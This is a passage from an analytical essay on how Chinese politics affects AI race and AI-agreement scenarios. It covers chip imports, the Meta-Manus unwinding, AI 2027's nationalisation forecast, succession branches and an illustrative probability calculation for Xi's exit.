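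Beijing then became the obstacle. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported in November that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong because the Chinese authorities wouldn't let them into the mainland. Reuters had put the number at 600,000, according to *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (Mark, 2026). The party prevailed over its own companies on imports.

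After more than a year of official pressure to buy Chinese chips, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the three largest buyers, still planned to spend heavily on Nvidia. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that they are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives because new American restrictions threaten a key source of their computing power.

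Nvidia announced on 17 November that it would stop selling H200s in China, a few days after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had helped to arrange the sales. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) recounts that Huang has since returned to the job, so the company could reverse its decision. The chips in Hong Kong would still need Beijing's permission.

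### Manus and the limits of leaving

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

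Meta bought the AI company Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Meta said the purchase was legal, but Beijing began a review almost at once. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the two companies to undo the deal, citing national security. Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had produced since the takeover.

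The founders wanted American money and to get away from Chinese politics. Meta wanted the product and the team, and Beijing wanted to keep both from coming under American control. Beijing succeeded, even though the seller was in Singapore and the buyer in California. Its leverage probably came from the founders' families and property in China, and from Chinese advertisers, who brought Meta about $18 billion in revenue in 2024.

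Beijing was able to undo Manus's sale to Meta, but so far it hasn't brought the company back to China. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Manus remains in Singapore with its founders back in charge, and mentions talks about making Tencent the largest shareholder. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) notes that Manus had raised another $500 million by October.

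### Party-state capitalism and its critics

Political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) that China has moved away from ordinary state capitalism, in which a government owns companies and directs investment mainly to make the economy grow. In the new system, the party's political survival comes before growth. Party organisations have spread through private companies, state investors have bought stakes in those companies, and the party expects political loyalty from businesses, including foreign ones. Whether a company is state-owned or private is now a weaker guide to who can give it orders.

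The crackdown of 2020–22 fits this account well, because a government that cared only about growth would hardly have destroyed so much wealth. The decision to leave Nvidia chips idle despite China's shortage of computing power fits too, though a government can also have sound economic reasons for wanting its own chip industry.

Other evidence shows considerable disorder under the party's control. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive China's AI as much as the state does, and that the two often push it in different directions. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its main model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut on its newest model. Companies also poach one another's researchers with offers worth millions. A planner in Beijing would be unlikely to choose either practice,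 since price wars leave less money for research and poaching moves talent between companies without adding any.

Local governments make this worse. Provincial leaders gain more from a success in their own province than from a national success based in another. Nearly all provincial governments, more than thirty by Lin's count, fund their own favoured AI companies. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments and does not mention national security.

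Government agencies also have different priorities. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Three months later, seven agencies, including the planning agency and the ministries for industry and science, issued the final version. It only asked companies to take steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted models not offered to the public. The arguments between the agencies are secret, but the rules became much easier for companies to meet once the agencies responsible for economic growth had signed them.

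These two bodies of evidence are compatible if companies can bargain over money, chips and technical rules but not over politics. Nobody in the industry openly disputes the party's right to censor a model, but many companies resist being told what to buy, either by objecting in private or by delaying. The commercial and technical decisions mostly matter more for scenarios, because a race depends on who gets the chips and what they train.

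American politicians tend to see only the party's control over AI companies. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's free release of its models as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. The state does support these releases with policy and money, but companies also have their own reasons, such as winning users abroad who wouldn't pay for a little-known Chinese product. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai warned in a 2022 article that foreign governments would come to treat all Chinese companies as arms of the party and restrict them. Such restrictions can make that view more accurate. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, are now moving towards the domestic chips that the party wanted them to buy.

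### *AI 2027*'s nationalisation, checked against events

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave dates and figures for the nationalisation in their story, so it is possible to check their forecast.

| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | China in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader commits fully to a race for AGI | The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on self-reliance in technology, but its AI programme is about spreading AI through the economy |
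| Companies have to share their research, and merge over the following year | Companies undercut one another and poach staff, with no public sign of a merger |
| Almost 50% of China's AI computing power works for one collective | No published evidence of any such collective; the largest companies set their own chip budgets |
| Over 80% of new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power plant | Data centres are spread over several provinces, and about 600,000 Nvidia chips have been waiting in Hong Kong |
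| The state builds secure housing for researchers, who will eventually move there | Leading researchers need permission to travel, but live and work where they did |

The available evidence suggests that the nationalisation hasn't happened. China could be hiding a smaller state project, but it could hardly hide one with half of the country's computing power, because the companies would have had to give up chips that their customers use every day.

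The idle chips in Hong Kong are the clearest departure from *AI 2027*. In the second half of 2027, the scenario's central site has computing power equal to 5 million Nvidia H100s, which are older than the H200 but do arithmetic about as fast. The Hong Kong chips would have supplied about 12% of that. A leadership that put the race to AGI above everything else would have sent them straight to its best laboratory. China's leaders apparently thought it more important to protect the market for Chinese chips.

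Kokotajlo and colleagues were right that Beijing would come to treat AI researchers as strategic assets and guard them. They were mainly wrong about the leadership's priorities. Unlike the General Secretary in their story, Xi doesn't seem to have put AGI ahead of manufacturing. Similarly, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are competing on several other kinds of progress, partly because of what Beijing emphasises and partly because of what they lack. The forecast could still come true later. A missed date in 2026 is fairly weak evidence about 2028, particularly if an American breakthrough changes minds in Beijing.

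### Three paths from here

| Path | What would happen | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Full centralisation | The state merges the leading laboratories, or takes command of their chips and staff | Compulsory sharing of research, a single buyer for advanced chips, leading companies no longer publishing their models |
| Arm's-length steering | Companies compete while the state invests, sets limits and blocks some deals | Founders keep control, share sales go ahead, several laboratories release rival models |
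| A crackdown that drives people and money away | Discipline frightens founders, researchers and private investors | The detention of a leading founder, a halted share sale, new start-ups that register abroad from the first day |

China is on the middle path, which looks the most likely for the next two years. That path has given the party several strong AI companies at modest cost, and the party can tighten each of its existing controls without merging the companies. It would probably centralise only after a shock, such as a war over Taiwan, clear American superintelligence, or a chip shortage so severe that no company could train a competitive model alone.

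The travel limits, the Manus order and the reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot are already signs of the crackdown path. State funds can replace private capital, at least for a while, but people are harder to replace. Yu notes that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, but many of them work abroad, and a rule that stops researchers from leaving also gives those abroad a reason not to return. Bloomberg's report similarly suggests that ambitious young specialists may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. If so, the damage would take years to appear, and Beijing could conclude in the meantime that its restrictions were working.

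### When a company has leverage over the party

Pejakovic (2026) reports in *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* that party officials worry about what AI means for their hold on power. AI could weaken them, for example, by making a company too important to punish.

A company gains leverage over the party only if the party would lose something vital by punishing it and couldn't get the same thing elsewhere. Size alone isn't enough. Ant had about a billion users, but regulators still stopped its share sale in a day, because Ant needed their licences and China's banks could lend without it. An AI laboratory might gain such leverage if the army, the police and the ministries all ran on its systems and only its engineers understood them. A party committee made up of the laboratory's own employees would be a poor safeguard, and so would a director with a 1% stake.

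Russia had a crude version of this problem. It relied on Wagner, a private military company, for some of the hardest fighting in Ukraine, and in June 2023 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent some of his men towards Moscow. He called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. His leverage didn't last because the regular army could take over Wagner's work. A laboratory with AI far ahead of everyone else's might be harder to replace.

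Competition between AI companies currently protects the party, because if DeepSeek stopped cooperating, Alibaba, ByteDance or Moonshot could take over much of its work within months. Full centralisation would remove this protection by putting the best researchers, most of the chips and the most capable AI under one group of managers. The party would appoint those managers, but it also appointed its generals, and Xi has since purged most of the members of his military commission. A leader who fears rivals therefore has a reason to keep several laboratories running, even if that means dividing China's scarce chips among them.

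## What a change in China would do to an AI scenario

A political crisis in China would probably matter less to an AI race than to an AI agreement. China is very unlikely to change leader during a two-year race, but has roughly an even chance of doing so during a ten-year agreement. The effect of a crisis on Chinese AI is harder to predict, because most of the changes it caused could either help or hurt. For example, a new leader might let idle foreign chips into the country, or might leave large projects waiting for approval.

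### Studies that let Chinese politics vary

Several research groups have imagined different political futures for China, though not with advanced AI in mind. The RAND study *China's Grand Strategy* (Scobell, Burke and colleagues, 2020) describes four versions of China in 2050. A triumphant China achieves nearly everything its leaders want, an ascendant China achieves much of it, and a stagnant China mostly fails. An imploding China has so many problems that communist rule is in danger.

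The RAND team studied how the party manages politics and society, along with its strategies for diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, and the armed forces. It then considered how well these might turn out over thirty years. Of its four scenarios, the team thought the ascendant and stagnant ones most plausible. It considered triumph the least likely because it would require three decades without a serious setback, and implosion unlikely because China's leaders have handled past crises well. The scenarios differ mostly in how successful the government is, and only implosion puts its survival in doubt. Technology is one of the areas in which China succeeds or fails.

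Scobell and colleagues advise the United States to prepare for a triumphant or ascendant China, because those would challenge the American military most. They expect an imploding China to be too preoccupied with domestic problems to cooperate with the United States or fight it. In an AI scenario, a government that distracted would not threaten anyone, but it might not be able to negotiate either.

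MERICS, a Berlin research institute that specialises in China, came closer to connecting politics with technology. Its *Shaky China* (2023) contains five scenarios for Xi Jinping's third term. The team narrowed 40 areas of Chinese development to 15 factors, including China's technological independence and its capacity for innovation. It wrote several possible outcomes for each factor, then used software to find combinations that didn't contradict each other.

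In the baseline, China muddles through. In the other four, described in MERICS's *Scenario descriptions*, politics and technology move together:

- In "Confrontational China", war over Taiwan seems imminent, and sanctions cut China off from the materials and talent it needs for advanced chips.
- In "Successful China", a few technological breakthroughs and a crisis in the West strengthen Xi enough for him to centralise power further.
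- In "Restrained China", an American-led coalition blocks China's technological progress, and many in the party blame Xi and start planning for the time after him.
- In "Reformist China", a crisis or Xi's departure leads the party back to collective leadership. It cares less about self-reliance, and Western countries become readier to sell it advanced technology.

"Reformist China" is the most useful of these for an AI scenario, although MERICS considered it the least likely. It suggests that a change of leader could make Chinese AI stronger but less threatening, because Washington might relax its chip controls while the two governments agreed a truce. AI scenarios tend to assume that a stronger China is also more hostile.

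The MERICS team also discussed a revolution that removes the party, but dropped the idea. MERICS's *Scenario methodology* explains that such an event seemed too unlikely, and its course too unpredictable, to be worth planning for, so readers can see that judgement and may disagree with it.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief works backwards from a hypothetical 2041 in which China has become the leading world power. One of its conditions for this outcome is a successful handover from Xi to leaders who share his vision. The article doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is, but it identifies succession as something that could go wrong.

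*China after Communism* (2025) assumes that the party has already fallen, which is where most scenarios stop. Its nine chapters discuss what should happen next to the army, the banks, the secret police and the constitution. Miles Yu, who advised the first Trump administration on China, edited the collection for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He calls a sudden collapse "not entirely unthinkable" and gives no probability. One contributor, Gordon Chang, forecast in 2001 that the party would fall within ten years.

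No chapter of the Hudson collection deals with AI, chips or data centres. The closest is Ryan Clarke's plan for China's biological laboratories, which calls for simultaneous operations to secure their perimeters and then remove or destroy what is inside. This would work badly for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because an engineer can copy them onto a drive and leave before anyone surrounds the building. Data centres are easier to secure because they are large, can't move and need a lot of electricity. So after a collapse, outsiders would have a better chance of controlling who can run powerful models than who has a copy.

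### Four branches and what each would change

An AI scenario depends on how fast China's AI improves, who commands its computing power and model weights, and how well China protects them from theft. It also depends on whether China will sign and keep an agreement, and on the risk of war over Taiwan. The table shows how four political changes might affect each of these.

| | Contested succession | Elite split | Prolonged unrest | Damaging control of companies |
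|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Slower if nobody dares approve large projects, faster if a new leader admits foreign chips | Slower if purges reach laboratories, faster if rival camps each back one | Slower if money goes to bailouts and police, faster if Beijing frees companies to revive growth | Slower as talent leaves, faster if pooled chips allow one huge training run |
| Command of computing power and weights | Companies day to day, but whoever controls the police can overrule them | Possibly different camps in different places | The centre, or provinces if it has to hand back powers | A few managers whom the party appoints |
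| Security against theft | Weaker if insiders want a way out, stronger if nervous leaders lock down the laboratories | Weaker if guards answer to rival camps, stronger if each camp hides its work | Weaker if staff are angry or unpaid, stronger if police watch everyone more closely | Stronger at one guarded site, but one breach could expose everything |
| Agreements | Nobody can sign for months, then a new leader may want calm abroad | One camp may sign while another cheats | More likely if China needs trade, less likely if leaders turn to nationalism | Easier for Beijing to enforce, harder for foreigners to check |
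| War over Taiwan | Invasion less likely, shows of force more likely | Less likely if leaders distrust their generals, more likely if a commander acts alone | Less likely if troops are needed at home, more likely if leaders think time is running out | More likely if China expects to fall permanently behind, less likely if it still hopes to buy foreign technology |

A contested succession would probably disrupt politics more than research, at least at first. Lavrentiy Beria ran both the Soviet secret police and the atomic bomb project when Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues arrested him in June, but the project's scientists still tested their first thermonuclear bomb in August. The project already had money, staff and a nearly finished design, so it could continue without him for a few weeks. Chinese AI companies could probably continue for longer, because they set most of their own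 budgets.

Decisions that only the top leaders can make would be disrupted more. During a leadership contest, officials might leave the idle Nvidia chips in Hong Kong to avoid choosing the wrong side. A winner who wanted business support could let all the chips into the mainland in a week, which would speed up Chinese AI more than most research breakthroughs do in a year.

The effect on theft depends mainly on what frightened individuals do. An AI researcher whose patron had just lost a power struggle might flee with model weights, much as Bo Xilai's police chief took his secrets to an American consulate. Chinese spying abroad could decrease, because a large operation against an American laboratory might need the leader's approval when nobody knows who the leader is, or increase, because an ambitious intelligence chief might order such an operation to impress the contenders.

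An elite split is more dangerous because the people who control the armed forces disagree. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria seized Algiers in a revolt against President de Gaulle while a nuclear device stood ready at a test site in the Algerian desert. Scientists exploded it on 25 April, as the revolt was failing. Historians still dispute whether the test was hastened for fear that the generals would capture the device. A government can explode a bomb to keep anyone else from getting it, but model weights aren't used up when they are run, so in a similar crisis it would need to know where every copy was.

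China's history shows that a strategic project can survive a serious split, though with losses. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, when armed factions were fighting in its cities. Zhou Enlai, the premier, protected the weapons programme from the worst of the disorder. Even so, members of a rival faction beat Yao Tongbin, a leading missile scientist, to death the following year. An AI project may be more vulnerable because its staff, unlike the weapons scientists of the 1960s, can get jobs abroad.

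Splits also make agreements less reliable, because the people who sign may not control everyone who has to comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began a large secret programme that violated it. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. If a divided China signed an AI agreement, the United States would need to inspect the army's data centres as well as the companies', and one Chinese faction might see the inspectors as spies for the other.

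RAND and MERICS disagree about what prolonged unrest would do to the risk of war. In RAND's scenario of an imploding China, leaders turn inward. In "Restrained China", MERICS says that economic trouble and challenges to Xi could lead directly to escalation over Taiwan. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, provides some evidence in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008). He examined 23 territorial disputes China has had since 1949 and found that it offered compromises in 17, usually when its leaders faced threats at home. For example, it settled its borders with Burma and Nepal after the Tibetan revolt of 1959.

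This generally supports RAND's view, but less so for Taiwan. Fravel found no such compromises over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau, which the party regards as part of the homeland. Unrest might therefore make Beijing more willing to sign an AI agreement but no more flexible about Taiwan.

Responding to unrest would also take chips and money that AI research could use. The police would want more computing power to analyse video and messages, and local governments would need funds for unpaid workers. But MERICS expects that a government under economic stress might loosen its rules for industries vital to growth, which would now surely include AI. If people were protesting because AI had taken their jobs, however, Beijing might slow the use of AI in offices while still funding the most advanced laboratories, so slower adoption wouldn't necessarily mean slower research.

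State control that damages companies would come gradually. Several leading Chinese laboratories publish their model weights, so nobody needs to steal those models. A state takeover would probably end these releases. China's secrets would then be better guarded but also more worth stealing, and foreign governments would lose one of their best ways to judge how good Chinese AI is. Centralisation would make it easier for Beijing to comply with an agreement but harder for Washington to check whether it was complying.

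Of the four, an elite split looks the most dangerous for an AI scenario, and a contested succession looks the most likely to come up in a long one. Damaging control of companies can happen without a crisis, so it could affect even a short scenario.

### How far current understandings depend on Xi

The United States and China now have several limited understandings on AI. President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic talks, according to Fudan University (2026). In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade talks. Xi then visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed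 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi wants AI to remain "under human control" but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

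Chinese officials present all this as Xi's personal achievement. Xi told Trump that the key to keeping up the momentum was to carry out what the two of them had agreed. His top diplomat, Wang Yi, had used almost the same words six days earlier (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue*, 2026). *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties* (Magnier, 2026) reports analysts' concern that official channels have shrunk, leaving diplomacy dependent on the two men's rapport.

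However, the official wording is weak evidence, because Chinese officials credit Xi with almost every policy. The institutions are better evidence, and they suggest the opposite. The September talks on AI took place within a ministry-run trade mechanism that had already met seven times. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the summit mainly for its working groups, which could help stop disputes from escalating. Officials can keep such groups going through a change of leaders unless someone orders them to stop.

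China's wider view of the United States doesn't seem to depend on Xi either. MERICS's *Political and social factors* says the party as a whole believes that any American administration will try to block China's rise. Hass (2026) argues in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* that Beijing has remained wary despite Trump's friendly gestures. A successor who shared this view would probably keep talking about AI accidents, which requires little of China, and would be as reluctant as Xi to accept limits on its AI.

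The understandings may depend more on Washington. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Trump as less willing to cooperate than Xi at the time of the Shenzhen meeting. The US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the meeting. An earlier channel failed even though Xi stayed in office. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular series of meetings followed, and President Biden left office eight months later.

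Xi's departure would probably mean a few missed summits and some months of delay for the two countries, while the working-level talks would continue. But those talks are easy to maintain because they require so little. A new leader would have much more reason to reconsider an agreement that limited training runs or admitted foreign inspectors.

### Whether agreements outlast leaders

International agreements often survive a change of leader. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China set out how they would handle Taiwan and begin to restore relations, survived Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974 and Mao's death in 1976. The two countries established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, lasted through the deaths of three Soviet leaders and the end of the Soviet Union, until the United States withdrew in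 2002.

Agreements also fail while the leaders who made them are still in power. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev's government promised to help Mao's China build an atomic bomb, but two years later it refused to deliver a sample weapon. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise, with Xi still in charge. In both cases, worsening relations between the two countries mattered more than who had signed the agreement.

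These cases were selected, so they show only that both outcomes happen. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel looked for a general pattern in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), a statistical study of military alliances. They found that a country is more likely to break an alliance when its new leader draws support from different groups in society than the previous leader did. This effect is weaker in democracies. A new leader with the same supporters makes much less difference.

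If AI agreements behave like alliances, how Xi is replaced matters more than the fact that he is replaced. A successor from his own circle would probably keep an agreement. A faction that came to power by blaming Xi for China's troubles might not, especially if it had called the agreement a surrender. The fall of the party would change the government's supporters most, but a weak new government might want American help badly enough to accept stricter terms.

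### A worked example

Suppose that the United States and China signed an AI agreement at the end of 2026 that was meant to last until the end of 2036. No such agreement exists, and Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely. For a contested succession to disturb it, Xi has to leave office, the succession has to turn into an open or drawn-out fight, and the fight has to damage the agreement. "Damage" here means that China leaves, openly breaks the terms or stops carrying them out for at least six months. The overall chance is the product of the three:

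**P(disturbed) = P(exit) × P(contest, given an exit) × P(damage, given a contest)**

All figures in the table are illustrative. The last two rows repeat the calculation for a two-year race that ends in 2028, where "damage" means the fight changes China's position in the race.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi leaves office by the end of 2036 | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| The succession is contested | 15% | 30% | 50% |
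| The contest does damage | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| **Ten-year agreement disturbed** | **1%** | **6%** | **20%** |
| Xi leaves office by the end of 2028 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| **Two-year race disturbed** | **0.2%** | **0.8%** | **4%** |

Only the chance of exit is based on much data. An average man of Xi's age has a 39% chance of dying within ten years, and the middle figure is somewhat higher to allow for retirement, illness and removal. The 30% chance of a contest is based on one power struggle, after Mao's death, and two peaceful handovers, in 2002 and 2012, under rules that Xi has since weakened. The 40% chance of damage is little more than a guess. The low and high columns assume that all three figures are wrong in the same direction, so the truth probably lies well between them.

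The agreement lasts five times as long as the race but is about seven times as likely to be disturbed, because the risk of death rises with age. A group planning for 2028 can reasonably ignore a 0.8% chance unless the consequences would be extreme, but a group designing an agreement for 2036 should take a 6% chance seriously, since it can still change the terms to make the agreement sturdier.

An uncontested succession could also end the agreement. If a successor who took over from Xi without a contest had a 10% chance of abandoning it, that would add 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 3.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 9.5%. More than a third of that risk would come from uncontested successions, which scenario writers would miss if they considered only coups and street battles.

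The same arithmetic applies to a change of president in the United States. The American constitution bars Trump from a third term, so the agreement would face a new president in January 2029. If that president had only a 10% chance of abandoning it, this one handover would threaten the agreement as much as a Chinese succession would over ten years. The 10% may be too low, since the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran less than three years after signing it, once a new president had taken office. A long scenario that includes a Chinese succession should therefore include American elections as well.

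### The case for leaving the regime fixed

There are good reasons to keep the party and its policies constant in a scenario. The yearly risk that the party falls is only about 1 to 3%, and forecasters who predicted its collapse have been wrong for decades. Specialists who expected calm in the short run have done better. In late 2025, a large majority of the 766 people surveyed for MERICS's *China Forecast 2026* (2025) thought serious disruption to China's political system or society was unlikely in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, they look right, even though the purges have been exceptional.

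Policy has also been steady, and the main pressures behind China's AI policy would remain after Xi. Any Chinese leader would want to avoid depending on American chips, would value AI for industry and policing, and would fear an opponent with superintelligence. A scenario writer may therefore see little difference between Xi and a new General Secretary who faces the same problems.

Adding the four changes as yes-or-no questions would turn Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds into 128, which is too many to plan for. The extra detail would also hide the factors that matter most, such as how fast AI improves.

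The strongest reason to leave a change in China out of a scenario is that its effects could go in either direction. It might speed up China's AI or slow it down, and might save an agreement or wreck it, so including it doesn't give a planner a new central forecast. The simplest story is arguably already a reasonable average of these possibilities, which is enough for a reader who wants to know roughly when China will reach some level of AI. But a reader who wants to know whether a plan is safe needs more than the average, because a plan can succeed on average and still fail badly in the worst cases. An agreement that would hold under any Chinese leader is better than one that would hold only under Xi, even if we can't tell whether the next leader will be friendlier.

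Published scenarios can also affect the politics they describe. Party officials who read an American plan in which their government falls may conclude that its authors want that to happen. This matters little for a forecast, but it is a good reason to leave a chapter on the party's collapse out of a proposal that asks Beijing to trust Washington for ten years. Its authors could study that possibility privately, or write only about a change of leader, which Chinese officials know must come eventually.

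The case for treating the regime as fixed is therefore convincing for a scenario that ends within two or three years and is mainly about American choices, such as export controls. It is weaker for scenarios that involve long agreements. It is also weak if China puts most of its computing power under one command, because whoever won a power struggle would also gain control of the AI project.

### When a branch is worth including

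A writer can decide about a particular political change with four questions:

1. Is it at least as likely, within the period of the scenario, as the least likely branch already in the story?
2. Would it change what a reader should do now?
3. Can the writer describe how it would begin and what would happen in the first few months?
4. Does it have effects that a simpler event, such as a chip shortage or an American election, wouldn't also produce?

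A branch that passes all four is worth including. One that fails only the third may still deserve a warning in the text, since an event can be important even if nobody can describe its course. MERICS could reasonably have treated revolution this way.

A contested succession in China is likely enough to include in a plan that runs to 2040, such as the AI Futures Project's. Xi will probably have left office by then. Planning for a contest would change what negotiators of a US-China agreement should do now. They could publish written terms, have China's legislature ratify them, and assign routine contact to agencies that will outlast both presidents. They could also agree in advance that inspections will continue during any change of leader, when each side will be most suspicious of the other. A scenario could easily describe the opening months, with a Central Committee meeting, rival claimants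 and unanswered messages from Washington. An American election could also end the agreement, but it wouldn't leave China unsure which leader to contact.

In a story about a race that ends in 2028, the same branch is too unlikely. Pressure on AI companies is more likely because it has already begun. Without inventing a coup, a death or a protest, a writer could have the current controls on travel, sales and chips tighten or loosen, which would change China's pace in the race within months.
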